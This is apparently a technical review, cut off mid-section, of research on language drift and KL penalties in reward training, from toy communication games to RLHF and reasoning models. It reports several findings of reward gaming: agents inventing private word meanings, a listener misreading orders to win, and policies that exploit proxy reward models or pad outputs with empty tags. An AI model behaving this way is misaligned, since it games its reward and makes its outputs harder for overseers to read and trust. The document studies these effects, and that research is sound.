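The simplest communication game is named after the philosopher David Lewis, who described signalling games in 1969. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the speaker sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values. The language has 25 words, one for each value, and a correct message names the object's five values in order. The speaker and listener first learned this language from 10 labelled objects. They then trained together on 30 more without labels and were rewarded when the listener reconstructed the object from the message. They were tested on about 3,100 other objects.

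Each word has exactly one correct use, so Lu and colleagues could map every property value to the words the speaker used for it. If the language is intact, every value maps to its own word. They also computed a language score (the share of words that were correct) and a task score (the share of properties the listener recovered).

The task score and the language score were both around 65% before joint training. Joint training raised both, but the task score ended up higher, so the listener was recovering some properties from the wrong words. Lu and colleagues tracked which words the speaker used for one value. At first the speaker most often used the right word, but during training the word for another value of the same property gradually replaced it, as if people had started to call red things "blue". A speaker and listener trained from scratch had a language score close to zero and used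 the same words for several values.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, show mathematically how such a swap can happen even when the listener starts out understanding the words. In their game, the speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The right button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the right message and l the probability that the listener does what the message says. The average reward is

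s × l + (1 − s) × (1 − l)

The expected reward equals 1 when the speaker and listener are both always right, and also when both are always wrong. If s is how often the speaker picks the right message and l is how often the listener obeys it, training changes s in proportion to l − ½ and l in proportion to s − ½. When s starts at 20% and l at 70%, the speaker improves at first, but the listener gets worse faster, and both s and l end at zero. The pair then plays perfectly, with "push red" meaning "push blue". This happens whenever s + l starts below 1.

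A KL penalty toward a text-only language model would not prevent agents from swapping the meanings of two messages that were equally plausible as English, because the reversed code and the correct one would incur the same penalty.

### The translation game

Real words have several senses and depend on context, so experiments with a 25-word language provide limited evidence about them. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game in natural language by splitting a translation task between two agents. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener, who sees only the English, translates it into German. The listener learns to make a human German translation of the original sentence more probable. The speaker's reward is the log-probability that the listener gives that human translation, and this reward does not depend on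 whether the English is correct.

Both networks began with ordinary English because each had first learned its half of the task from translated talks. For the joint training, Lee and colleagues used photo captions that exist in all three languages. They kept the human English captions out of training and used them only to score the speaker's messages.

The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation. Higher German BLEU means more of the content got through. English BLEU falls as the messages move away from what a person would have written, though it doesn't distinguish a missing "the" from a wrong noun. Speakers tended to repeat words at great length, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence.

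The experiments tested two constraints, each of which added a term to the speaker's reward. The likelihood constraint added the log-probability of the speaker's message under a separate English language model. The grounding constraint added a score from an image-retrieval model for how well the message matched the captioned photograph.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
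| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| No constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Grounding only | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Likelihood, Wikipedia text | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Likelihood, Wikipedia text, and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Likelihood, image captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Likelihood, image captions, and grounding | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the German BLEU score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. The likelihood reward recovered most of the lost English and improved the German too. Switching its language model from Wikipedia text to image captions added more than 3 points of English BLEU. Grounding added about 2 points with the Wikipedia model and about 1 with the caption model. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by more than a point in some conditions, so the exact benefit of grounding is uncertain, although a statistical test on paired sentences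 found a difference for every language model.

### Which words the likelihood reward restored

Small grammatical words count heavily toward BLEU scores, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often the speaker produced each kind of word when the human translation contained it. The likelihood reward raised the rate for "to" from 22% with the unconstrained speaker to 55%, and the rate for determiners such as "the" and "a" from 57% to 72%. The rates for nouns and verbs barely changed, from 38% to 39% and from 17% to 18%, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding grounding raised nouns to 43%, verbs to 26% and adjectives to 33%. Good synonyms count as misses, so these rates understate how much meaning survived, but they suggest that the likelihood reward mostly improved grammar.

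For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the speaker with the likelihood reward wrote "a old man in a jacket", and the listener's German output also left out the colour. The version with grounding kept the word "black".

One speaker wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions that had "child" in the human English. In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the listener correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child". No training text had linked the two words, so the two agents must have developed this meaning during the game. Lee and colleagues saw fewer such swaps with the likelihood reward, and none once they added grounding.

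The likelihood reward also changed word frequencies. The unconstrained speaker underused the most common words, while the speaker with the likelihood reward overused them and used fewer distinct tokens on the test captions than the pretrained speaker (2,438 compared with 2,867). It also wrote far too many quotation marks, which are common in the texts used to train language models but rare in captions. A likelihood reward thus passes on the biases of its language model, whether or not they suit the task.

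### Why a KL penalty did worse than no constraint

Lu and colleagues ran the translation game with a different training method, which passes the error in the German back through the listener to the speaker. Their unconstrained pair of agents gained 11.3 BLEU points in German. The researchers report a loss of 10.2 points in English, but their results table implies a loss of 14.9.

They also measured structural drift, using the negative log-likelihood of the messages under a language model trained on captions, which is lower for more fluent text. To measure semantic drift, they gave each message to an image-retrieval model and recorded how often it found the right photograph among 20. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

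| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| No constraint | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| No constraint, length capped | 26.9 | 23.4 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Human translations mixed in | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

In this table, fluency and meaning do not always change together. When Lu and colleagues capped the length of the messages, the English was almost as unnatural as without the cap, but it was nearly as useful for identifying the photograph as the pretrained speaker's English. Seeded iterated learning produced more fluent English than the pretrained speaker, but it was no more useful for identifying the photograph.

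Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty toward the caption language model, with β at 0.1. The result was worse than with no constraint, in both German and English, and other values of β did no better. They attribute this mainly to the randomness that the penalty encourages. For a given French sentence, the KL divergence is

KL(speaker‖language model) = −H − E[ln p(message)]

Here H is the entropy of the speaker's messages, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and p is the probability that the language model assigns to a message. A speaker can therefore reduce the penalty by writing more probable English or by choosing its messages more randomly.

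Suppose the language model gives a good translation a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a bad one 1 in 3,000. Always sending the good translation has a divergence of 6.91 nats, while choosing between the two at random has a divergence of 6.76, so the KL penalty is smaller for a speaker that is wrong half the time. Without the entropy term, the values are 6.91 and 7.46, so always sending the good translation is penalised less. When Lu and colleagues removed the entropy term, leaving only a likelihood reward, the speaker did better than the unconstrained one in both languages, but it still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

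The language model also doesn't receive the French as input, which adds to the problem. As with the code for sun and rain, the penalty includes all the information that the English carries about the French. Even a perfect translation that picks out one of a thousand equally likely captions incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. A reference model given the French would assign high probability to translations close to the right one, so the penalty would be small. In RLHF, the reference model receives the same prompt as the policy, so the failure of this KL baseline is weak evidence against the penalties that developers use in chatbots.

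### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning uses no language model. It is based on research into how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The training repeats three steps:

1. A copy of the current speaker, called the teacher, trains with the listener on the task for 4,000 steps. Its English improves the German but begins to drift.
2. The teacher translates a set of French sentences, and the original speaker, called the student, learns to imitate the translations for only 200 steps.
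3. The listener adjusts to the student for 300 steps, and the student becomes the starting point for the next round.

A short period of imitation is meant to teach the student the regular patterns in the teacher's language but not its irregularities. In most rounds, the student's English was more fluent than the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English quickly got worse while the German kept improving. The pressure to drift therefore remained, even after tens of thousands of steps.

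The main rival method mixes human translations into the joint training. In the first study, this kept the English intact but made the German slightly worse. A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), trained for longer and found that the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human translations more weight only delayed the collapse. Seeded iterated learning avoided it, but the speaker came to assign much lower probability to human translations. Measuring the fluency of the speaker's output cannot reveal this weakness, because the English it writes is still plausible. Combining the two methods avoided the collapse and reduced the weakness.

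Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, re-ran the translation game but could not reproduce the earlier success of seeded iterated learning. The method did not beat unconstrained training, even after they tuned it extensively and corresponded with its inventors.

### The image reference game

In the game that produced "Mike has a hat", Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people could act on the speaker's messages, which none of the translation experiments did. The speaker started as a captioning model trained on about 8,000 cartoon scenes, each with about six human captions. It was then trained for reward alongside a listener that had to pick the described scene from a pair. Afterwards, people took the listener's place and made 400 choices for each speaker, each between two similar scenes.

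Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by a message's log-probability under a language model that hadn't seen the picture. For semantic drift, they used the log-probability under a model that had seen it, and also counted how many of the message's words appeared in the human captions. For pragmatic drift, they compared the trained listener's success with people's.

| Speaker | Trained listener | Human listeners | Log-probability of message | Words found in human captions |
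|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | 73% |
| Reward, no KL term | 82% | 62% | −442 | 33% |
| Reward with KL term | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | 70% |

The KL term almost completely repaired the grammar and brought word choice close to that of human captions. It also halved the gap between the trained listener and people. Human success rose from 62% to 69%, a difference of about two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real. But people did better still with the captioning model that had received no reward, so even with the KL term, training for communication had made the speaker harder for people to understand.

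With the KL term, one message read "mike is sitting on the tent". This is good English, but Mike was not on the tent. Such errors do not always come from reward training. For the same picture, the captioning model generated a description of Mike wearing a hat, but it was Jenny who wore one.

The message "the tent is in the tree", for a tent on the ground, came from a different kind of speaker, which left the captioning model unchanged and learned only which of 20 sampled captions to send. Choosing from 20 samples can make a message at most 20 times as probable, so this speaker's KL divergence from the sampling distribution was at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The speaker could still send a caption that misused "tree", because the captioning model sometimes produced such captions. Overall, though, this tight limit worked well. People chose correctly 81% of the time with this speaker and 86% with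 a variant that estimated how a listener would interpret each caption.

Replacing the listener helped about as much as adding the KL term. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on informative human captions, froze it, and used it to reward a new speaker, which was also trained with a KL term. The success rate of human listeners rose from 69% to 75%.

### Human sentences with new meanings

Restricting the speaker to sentences that people wrote should constrain it more than any likelihood reward would. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in the version of the game that produced "Mike has a hat". When training changed only the choice of caption, people succeeded 92% of the time, slightly more often than the trained listener. When training also changed how both networks processed images, the trained listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%, so the private meanings reduced people's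 accuracy only a little.

Jacob and colleagues found a larger shift in a strategy game. A speaker gave orders to a listener that controlled an army. The speaker could choose only from the 500 most common instructions in a collection written by human players, and the reward depended only on winning. After joint training, the listener often built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger in the game, so a listener that made this substitution won more often. The meaning of "swordman" changed more than the meanings of other unit names.

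The change here was in the listener, so a KL penalty on the speaker's messages would not have affected it directly. Jacob and colleagues reduced the misreadings by having one listener serve several speakers, each playing under different rules, so that a misreading that helped under one set of rules could hurt under another. For each type of unit ordered, they measured how often the listener built the wrong one. The sum of these rates fell from 2.98 to 1.98, so many of the misreadings remained.

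### Small agents and present systems

The likelihood rewards restored grammar well, and so did the KL term in the image game. Their effect on meaning was smaller and was partly a side effect of better grammar, since gibberish conveys little to a human reader. They did not reliably prevent fluent but false sentences, or keep words from taking on meanings that only the agents shared. Information about the picture helped with content words, and keeping the listener fixed during training made the speaker easier for people to understand.

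It is less clear how much of this carries over to current language models. The translation game used recurrent networks with 256 hidden units, and their English was poor from the start. For a caption about a man and a woman fishing at the beach, Lu and colleagues' pretrained speaker wrote "a man and a woman is a woman". With models this weak, it can be hard to tell a new meaning from an ordinary mistake.

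The amount of drift also depended on training details. Lee and colleagues' unconstrained speaker lost about 15 points of English BLEU, but a similar recurrent model lost only 2.6 when Noukhovitch and colleagues re-ran the game. When they used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, English BLEU fell from 36.2 to 29.6 without a constraint and to 30.8 with a KL penalty. The penalty therefore prevented little of the drift, but the reference was again a language model that did not receive the French text as input.

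The most important difference from RLHF is probably that the listener changes during training, whereas the reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed. The policy may exploit errors in a fixed reward model, but the two can't develop a new code together. *Know your audience* (2022) describes a captioning model trained with two fixed listeners and rewarded when one understood its captions and the other didn't. The captions changed to suit the first listener but showed little structural, semantic or pragmatic drift.

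In other kinds of training, the listener again changes along with the speaker. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites the experiment by Lee and colleagues as a precedent for what could happen when several language models train together over many interactions. A reasoning model reads its own working as it continues, so the same training changes both how it writes a word and how it responds to it. But its reward usually depends on the final answer, which it can reach without fitting information into a short message for a partner. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* makes a similar distinction. It treats the early games as evidence that a reward for communication can produce new language, and tests separately whether a reward for correct answers does so in transformers.

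## Experiments that trade reward-model score against distance from the reference model

A policy trained against a fixed reward model can learn to write text that the reward model scores too highly. To study this, researchers train policies to different distances from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, and plot each policy's reward against its distance. Most of these experiments measure response quality. They provide evidence about word senses mainly when the researchers print or analyse the text itself.

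### How to read a plot of reward against KL

These experiments plot each policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model, which is often shown on a square-root scale. Each point is one policy, taken from the end of a training run or from a checkpoint along the way. The reference model has a divergence of zero. The frontier is the line through the highest reward that any policy reaches at each divergence. A change to training that raises the frontier gives policies more reward for the same drift, while one that only moves policies along it changes how far they drift but not the best reward available at a given divergence.

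These experiments plot reward-model score against KL divergence rather than the penalty coefficient β because runs with the same β can end at different distances from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes saw quite different divergences when they changed only the random seed, so for some tasks they used a controller that adjusted β to reach a target KL.

Reward tends to rise with the square root of KL. To see why, suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), as the best policy does, shifts this distribution to the right by 1/β without changing its shape. A shift of s takes a KL of s²/2 nats, so the gain in reward is √(2 × KL). For example, a gain of 2 takes 2 nats and a gain of 4 takes 8. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for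 reward optimization*, prove that no policy can gain more reward for a given KL when rewards are normally distributed.

If the vertical axis shows the score that training maximised, a rising line shows only that training raised that score. Researchers need a separate judge to find out whether the responses improved.

### Weak and strong penalties in 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues made an early plot of reward against distance from the reference model, using a small GPT-2 model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. Policies that moved further from the reference model got higher rewards but wrote less natural text. The researchers also estimated the highest reward possible at each distance by reweighting a large number of samples from the reference model. Policies trained on two million continuations fell well below this limit, so part of their drift had gained no reward. Longer training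 closed most of the gap.

Without a penalty, this model wrote gibberish. A larger model, fine-tuned with a KL target of 10 nats on people's judgments of which continuations were happiest, wrote ordinary English. In one continuation, a constable waves visitors into a police station, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales". Ziegler and colleagues print nine continuations from this fine-tuned model and nine from the reference model for the same three passages. Some form of "smile" appears in seven of the fine-tuned model's continuations and in none of the reference model's, so the word became far more common, but it kept its usual sense.

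The penalty also allowed policies to change strategy. Policies trained to summarise directly from pretrained GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of their sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Copied words keep the meanings they had in the source, and the researchers judged 55 of 60 of these summaries accurate, compared with 12 of 60 for the reference model. This behaviour came from the reward, since labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy and some probably checked for copying because it was quick.

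A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues accidentally tested what the KL penalty protects. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever labelers disliked. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because the reward in the code already included the penalty, and flipping it would have rewarded the policy for moving away from the reference model. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, so the two flips cancelled out and the penalty still kept the policy close to the reference model. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The output was so bad because it was readable and used words in their usual senses. The penalty had preserved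 the language even though training pursued the opposite of its intended aim.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers trained summarisation policies at a range of β values against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. More optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement, an effect called overoptimisation, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

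The paper prints eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model. The task called for fewer than 48 tokens, so the divergence is more than 5 nats per token, about ten times the shift from "good" to "delightful" in the earlier example. A summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelt form of "thoughtwise" and a plea with "pls". The researchers note that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of each post.

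These summaries show all three kinds of change. Some words became extremely frequent, some appeared in unexpected places, and at least one also lost much of its meaning. Half of the summaries use "policy" for whatever the writer is complaining about, including a roommate who pockets rent and a man's own failure to take up gymnastics. A reader can guess what the word stands for only from the rest of the summary.

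### Where more optimisation starts to do harm

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at hundreds of points along a curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

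For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − γ ln d), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and γ depend on the proxy. The paper writes γ as β, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Larger proxies had a smaller γ and nearly the same α. The curve is a fit to data and fails very close to zero, where its slope would be infinite.

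Take α = 1 and γ = 0.4 as an illustration.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

The gold score peaks where ln d = α/γ − 1, which here corresponds to a KL of about 20 nats. It returns to zero when d is e times larger, so the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the values of α and γ.

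The value of β determines where on this curve training stops. Suppose the proxy score is √KL. Training then maximises √KL − β × KL and stops where √KL = 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the policy ends at 25 nats with a gold score of 1.78. Halving β to 0.05 quadruples the distance to 100 nats and lowers the gold score by more than half, to 0.79.

Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the decline in the gold score comes from text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length where it no longer helps. If the proxy's error were only independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, but the gold score would keep rising. With equal variances for the noise and the gold score, it would rise half as much as the proxy score. This reasoning would also fail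 for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analyse, because they are not normally distributed.

Overoptimisation can occur without language drift, although the two occurred together in the summaries at 250 nats. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The tornado answer is wrong and repetitive, but it is understandable English and uses "tornado" in its usual sense.

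### A penalty or fewer training steps

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on the policy's distance from the initial model. With a larger β, the policy settled earlier and closer to the initial model, but its gold score was the same as that of a run without a penalty at the same distance. On this evidence, the penalty's effect on the gold score resembles early stopping.

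Penalised policies got a higher proxy score at a given KL, but their gold-model score did not measurably improve, so the additional reward came from the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, also limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next. This limit slows drift from the reference model even without an explicit penalty, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

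If the finding holds in general, a developer who wants better responses could avoid the penalty's overhead by dropping it and stopping training sooner. The finding is less informative about vocabulary, because two policies with the same KL and gold score may differ in which words they use, and the gold score would not show that difference.

Later work supports the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, Gao's formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the rise and fall seems better established than the exact formula. Response length can earn undeserved reward, but correcting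 for it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues also account for the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible gain is about √(2 × min(KL, ln(pM))) standard deviations, where M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving more than ln(pM) nats from the reference model brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. This limit grows slowly as comparisons are added. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 6.4 to 12.6 nats and increases the largest possible gain by about 40%.

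They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, the square root of ln M explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gold scores, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written instead of training policies, so no new kind of text could appear. The results support the square-root rise but don't show whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping.

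### Reward gained per unit of drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods by their whole frontiers of reward against drift. When one method gets more reward but also drifts further, its frontier may be better, worse or the same. Their method, Elastic Reset, keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At intervals it resets the policy to this average and the average to the original model. The resets described earlier instead updated the reference model to match the policy.

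In one test, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive completions. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured drift by the model's perplexity on real reviews, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Sentiment reward | Perplexity on human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |

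The final scores differ by less than their margins of error, but Elastic Reset had less drift at every level of reward along the frontier. An increase in perplexity from 32.45 to 33.45 is only 0.03 nats per token. Perplexity on human text resembles a forward KL because it measures how well the model still predicts what people write. A model may predict human text nearly as well as before and yet write much more positive reviews.

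With PPO, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that larger values of β gave a better frontier but slower training. They measured reward with the same model that training maximised. Gao and colleagues also saw an improvement on that kind of score, but none on the score from a gold model. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of relying on the training reward and say that no open benchmark with a gold model existed.

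The Elastic Reset experiments also included a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to answer technical questions. PPO with a KL penalty raised the model's perplexity on such text from 4.43 to 4.62 and lowered the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. Elastic Reset raised perplexity to 4.57 and left the share at 11.0%. The benchmark has 164 problems, so PPO's drop is about five problems and may be partly chance. Elastic Reset also ended with a smaller KL divergence from the original model at about the same reward, so its better benchmark result may simply reflect less drift.

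### When the reference model has bad habits

A strong pull toward the reference model may be a disadvantage when the reward checks content directly. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was a classifier's log-probability that the article entails the summary. The supervised reference model had learned from the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts missing from the rest of the article. Earlier research had found that the rest of the article supported only about 20% of these sentences.

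Roit and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, with the remaining weight on the entailment reward. People then judged 100 summaries from each model.

| Model | Classifier finds summary supported | People find summary supported | People find summary comprehensible | Overlap with original summary (ROUGE-L) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference model | 64% | 27% | 99% | 37.6 | 21.7 |
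| KL weight 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 98% | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| KL weight 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 99% | 34.8 | 17.7 |

The stronger penalty kept the summaries closer to the originals in wording and length, and also kept more of the unsupported claims. The weaker penalty doubled the share of summaries that people found supported, with no detectable loss of comprehensibility. People also rated its summaries higher for conciseness and for covering the important points.

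The researchers changed the sampling temperature together with the penalty weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. They used a temperature of 1 with the weaker penalty and 0.3 with the stronger, and both settings affect how far a policy moves from the reference model. But the weaker setting clearly didn't make the summaries hard to read. The reward is a likely reason, because an entailment classifier learns from ordinary English and would often reject a summary that used words in nonstandard senses. The classifier can make mistakes, and it passed 95% of the summaries while human raters passed only 57%, although the raters were told to answer "no" for any slight fault.

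### Does the penalty make summaries neutral?

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue that the penalty flattens the emotional tone of text. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier and calculated the variance of the scores. A low variance means that the summaries are similarly emotional.

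| Training | β | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

Variance falls as β rises, and Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the penalty suppresses emotional words. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and also found the RLHF summaries more neutral, rating them 2.1 for expressiveness on average, compared with 3.4 for the SFT summaries. These ratings suggest that some part of the training probably did flatten the tone.

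It is much less clear that the penalty was responsible. The SFT model is the reference, so a stronger penalty should hold the policy closer to it, and with a large enough β the variance has to return to 0.210. In these runs, the variance moved steadily away from that value as β increased. It could in principle dip before returning, or something may have gone wrong in training at high β. The paper doesn't report each policy's distance from the SFT model, which would show whether the penalty was working as intended. It also has no run with β at zero, which would show how much flattening the reward causes alone.

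The paper's other main evidence is an attribution analysis, which splits the pressure on emotional words between the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of updates. According to the paper, the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution, but in its results table, 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own attribution. The positive and negative shares add up to 1 for each component separately: 0.18 and 0.82 for the penalty, 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the update limit. The penalty's share of all the suppression could be large or tiny, depending on the size of each component.

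The figure would likely be mostly negative for any kind of word, because on average a policy gives the words it writes a higher log-probability than the reference model does. This average difference is the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Without the same figures for neutral words, the 82% result does not show that emotional words are penalized more. The penalty lowers the probability of words that the policy uses more than the reference model would and raises it for words that the policy uses less, so if the policy had begun to avoid "furious", the penalty would have pushed the word's probability back up.

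The strongest evidence for the paper's claim is that the variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 when Krasitskii and colleagues weakened the penalty by 30% on emotional words only. But interpolating between their other runs suggests that reducing β uniformly by 30%, from 0.10 to 0.07, would give about 0.159. Targeting emotional words therefore seems to add almost nothing, and it remains unclear why a weaker penalty brings the policy closer to its reference.

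Even if the flattening is real, the remaining words still mean the same thing. When a plain statement of the facts replaces "deeply concerning", the reader loses information about how the original writer felt, just as a reader loses information when both middling and strong essays are called "good".

### What a single KL figure hides

The KL divergence in these plots is an average over responses of a sum over tokens, so very different changes can produce the same number. A divergence of 10 nats could come from any of the following:

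- a modest shift of 0.42 nats at each of 24 tokens, as in the continuations full of smiles
- one word per response that the reference model would use once in 22,000 cases, with everything else unchanged
- one response in 25 that is as garbled as the summaries at 250 nats, and 24 that are normal

A reader could enjoy the first policy's text, would notice the second's odd word at once, and might never see the third's bad response. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially and add little KL divergence. They advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference model than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain.

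Closeness to the reference model also poorly predicts which responses people prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers chose between pairs of summaries from the same model. For pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, they chose the summary with the higher probability under that model 54% of the time. For pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, the figure was 47%, slightly below chance.

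Developers could get more detail with almost no extra computation, because training with a penalty already computes the log ratio of the two models' probabilities at every token. Sorting these ratios by word would show which words had become more common and in what contexts, but not whether a word still meant the same thing. Both "smile" in the happy continuations and "policy" in the garbled summaries would appear as overused words, and someone would have to read the texts to find that only "smile" had kept its meaning.

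## Experiments on reasoning models trained with and without the penalty

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train many of them by RLVR, in which a program checks the final answer. The policy can't raise its score by using phrases that a reward model overrates, but it also gets no reward for writing clearly. Many developers have also lowered the KL penalty's weight β, started replacing the reference model during training, or dropped the penalty altogether. If a weaker penalty lets a model use words in senses of its own, the effect should appear in these models.

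### How a reward for the answer affects the wording

Most of these recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy generates a group of responses to each question, often 16, and a program scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it applies equally to every token in the response. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct responses more probable, including words that had nothing to do with reaching the answer.

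Training does not, on average, make a word more common if the word is unrelated to correctness, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. But the word can still become more common by chance in a single group. If "hence" appears in three of the 16 responses and two of those three are correct, the three responses' advantages add up to 2.89, and training makes "hence" more common. The reward does not later correct this increase as long as the answers stay right.

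*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that received one other reward, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The developers left the reasoning itself unconstrained and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model with similar rewards sometimes wrote nothing between its reasoning tags. When the developers added a reward for length, some responses simply contained extra tags.

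Like PPO, GRPO limits how far training can push a token's probability in one round, a rule called clipping. With the usual setting, training stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, raises this limit to 28% so that rare tokens can become common sooner. The limit applies to the change since the policy last generated responses, so it resets every round and doesn't keep the policy near any fixed model. Under the 28% limit, for example, a token with a probability of 1% could reach 52% in 16 rounds.

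### Smaller coefficients and moving references

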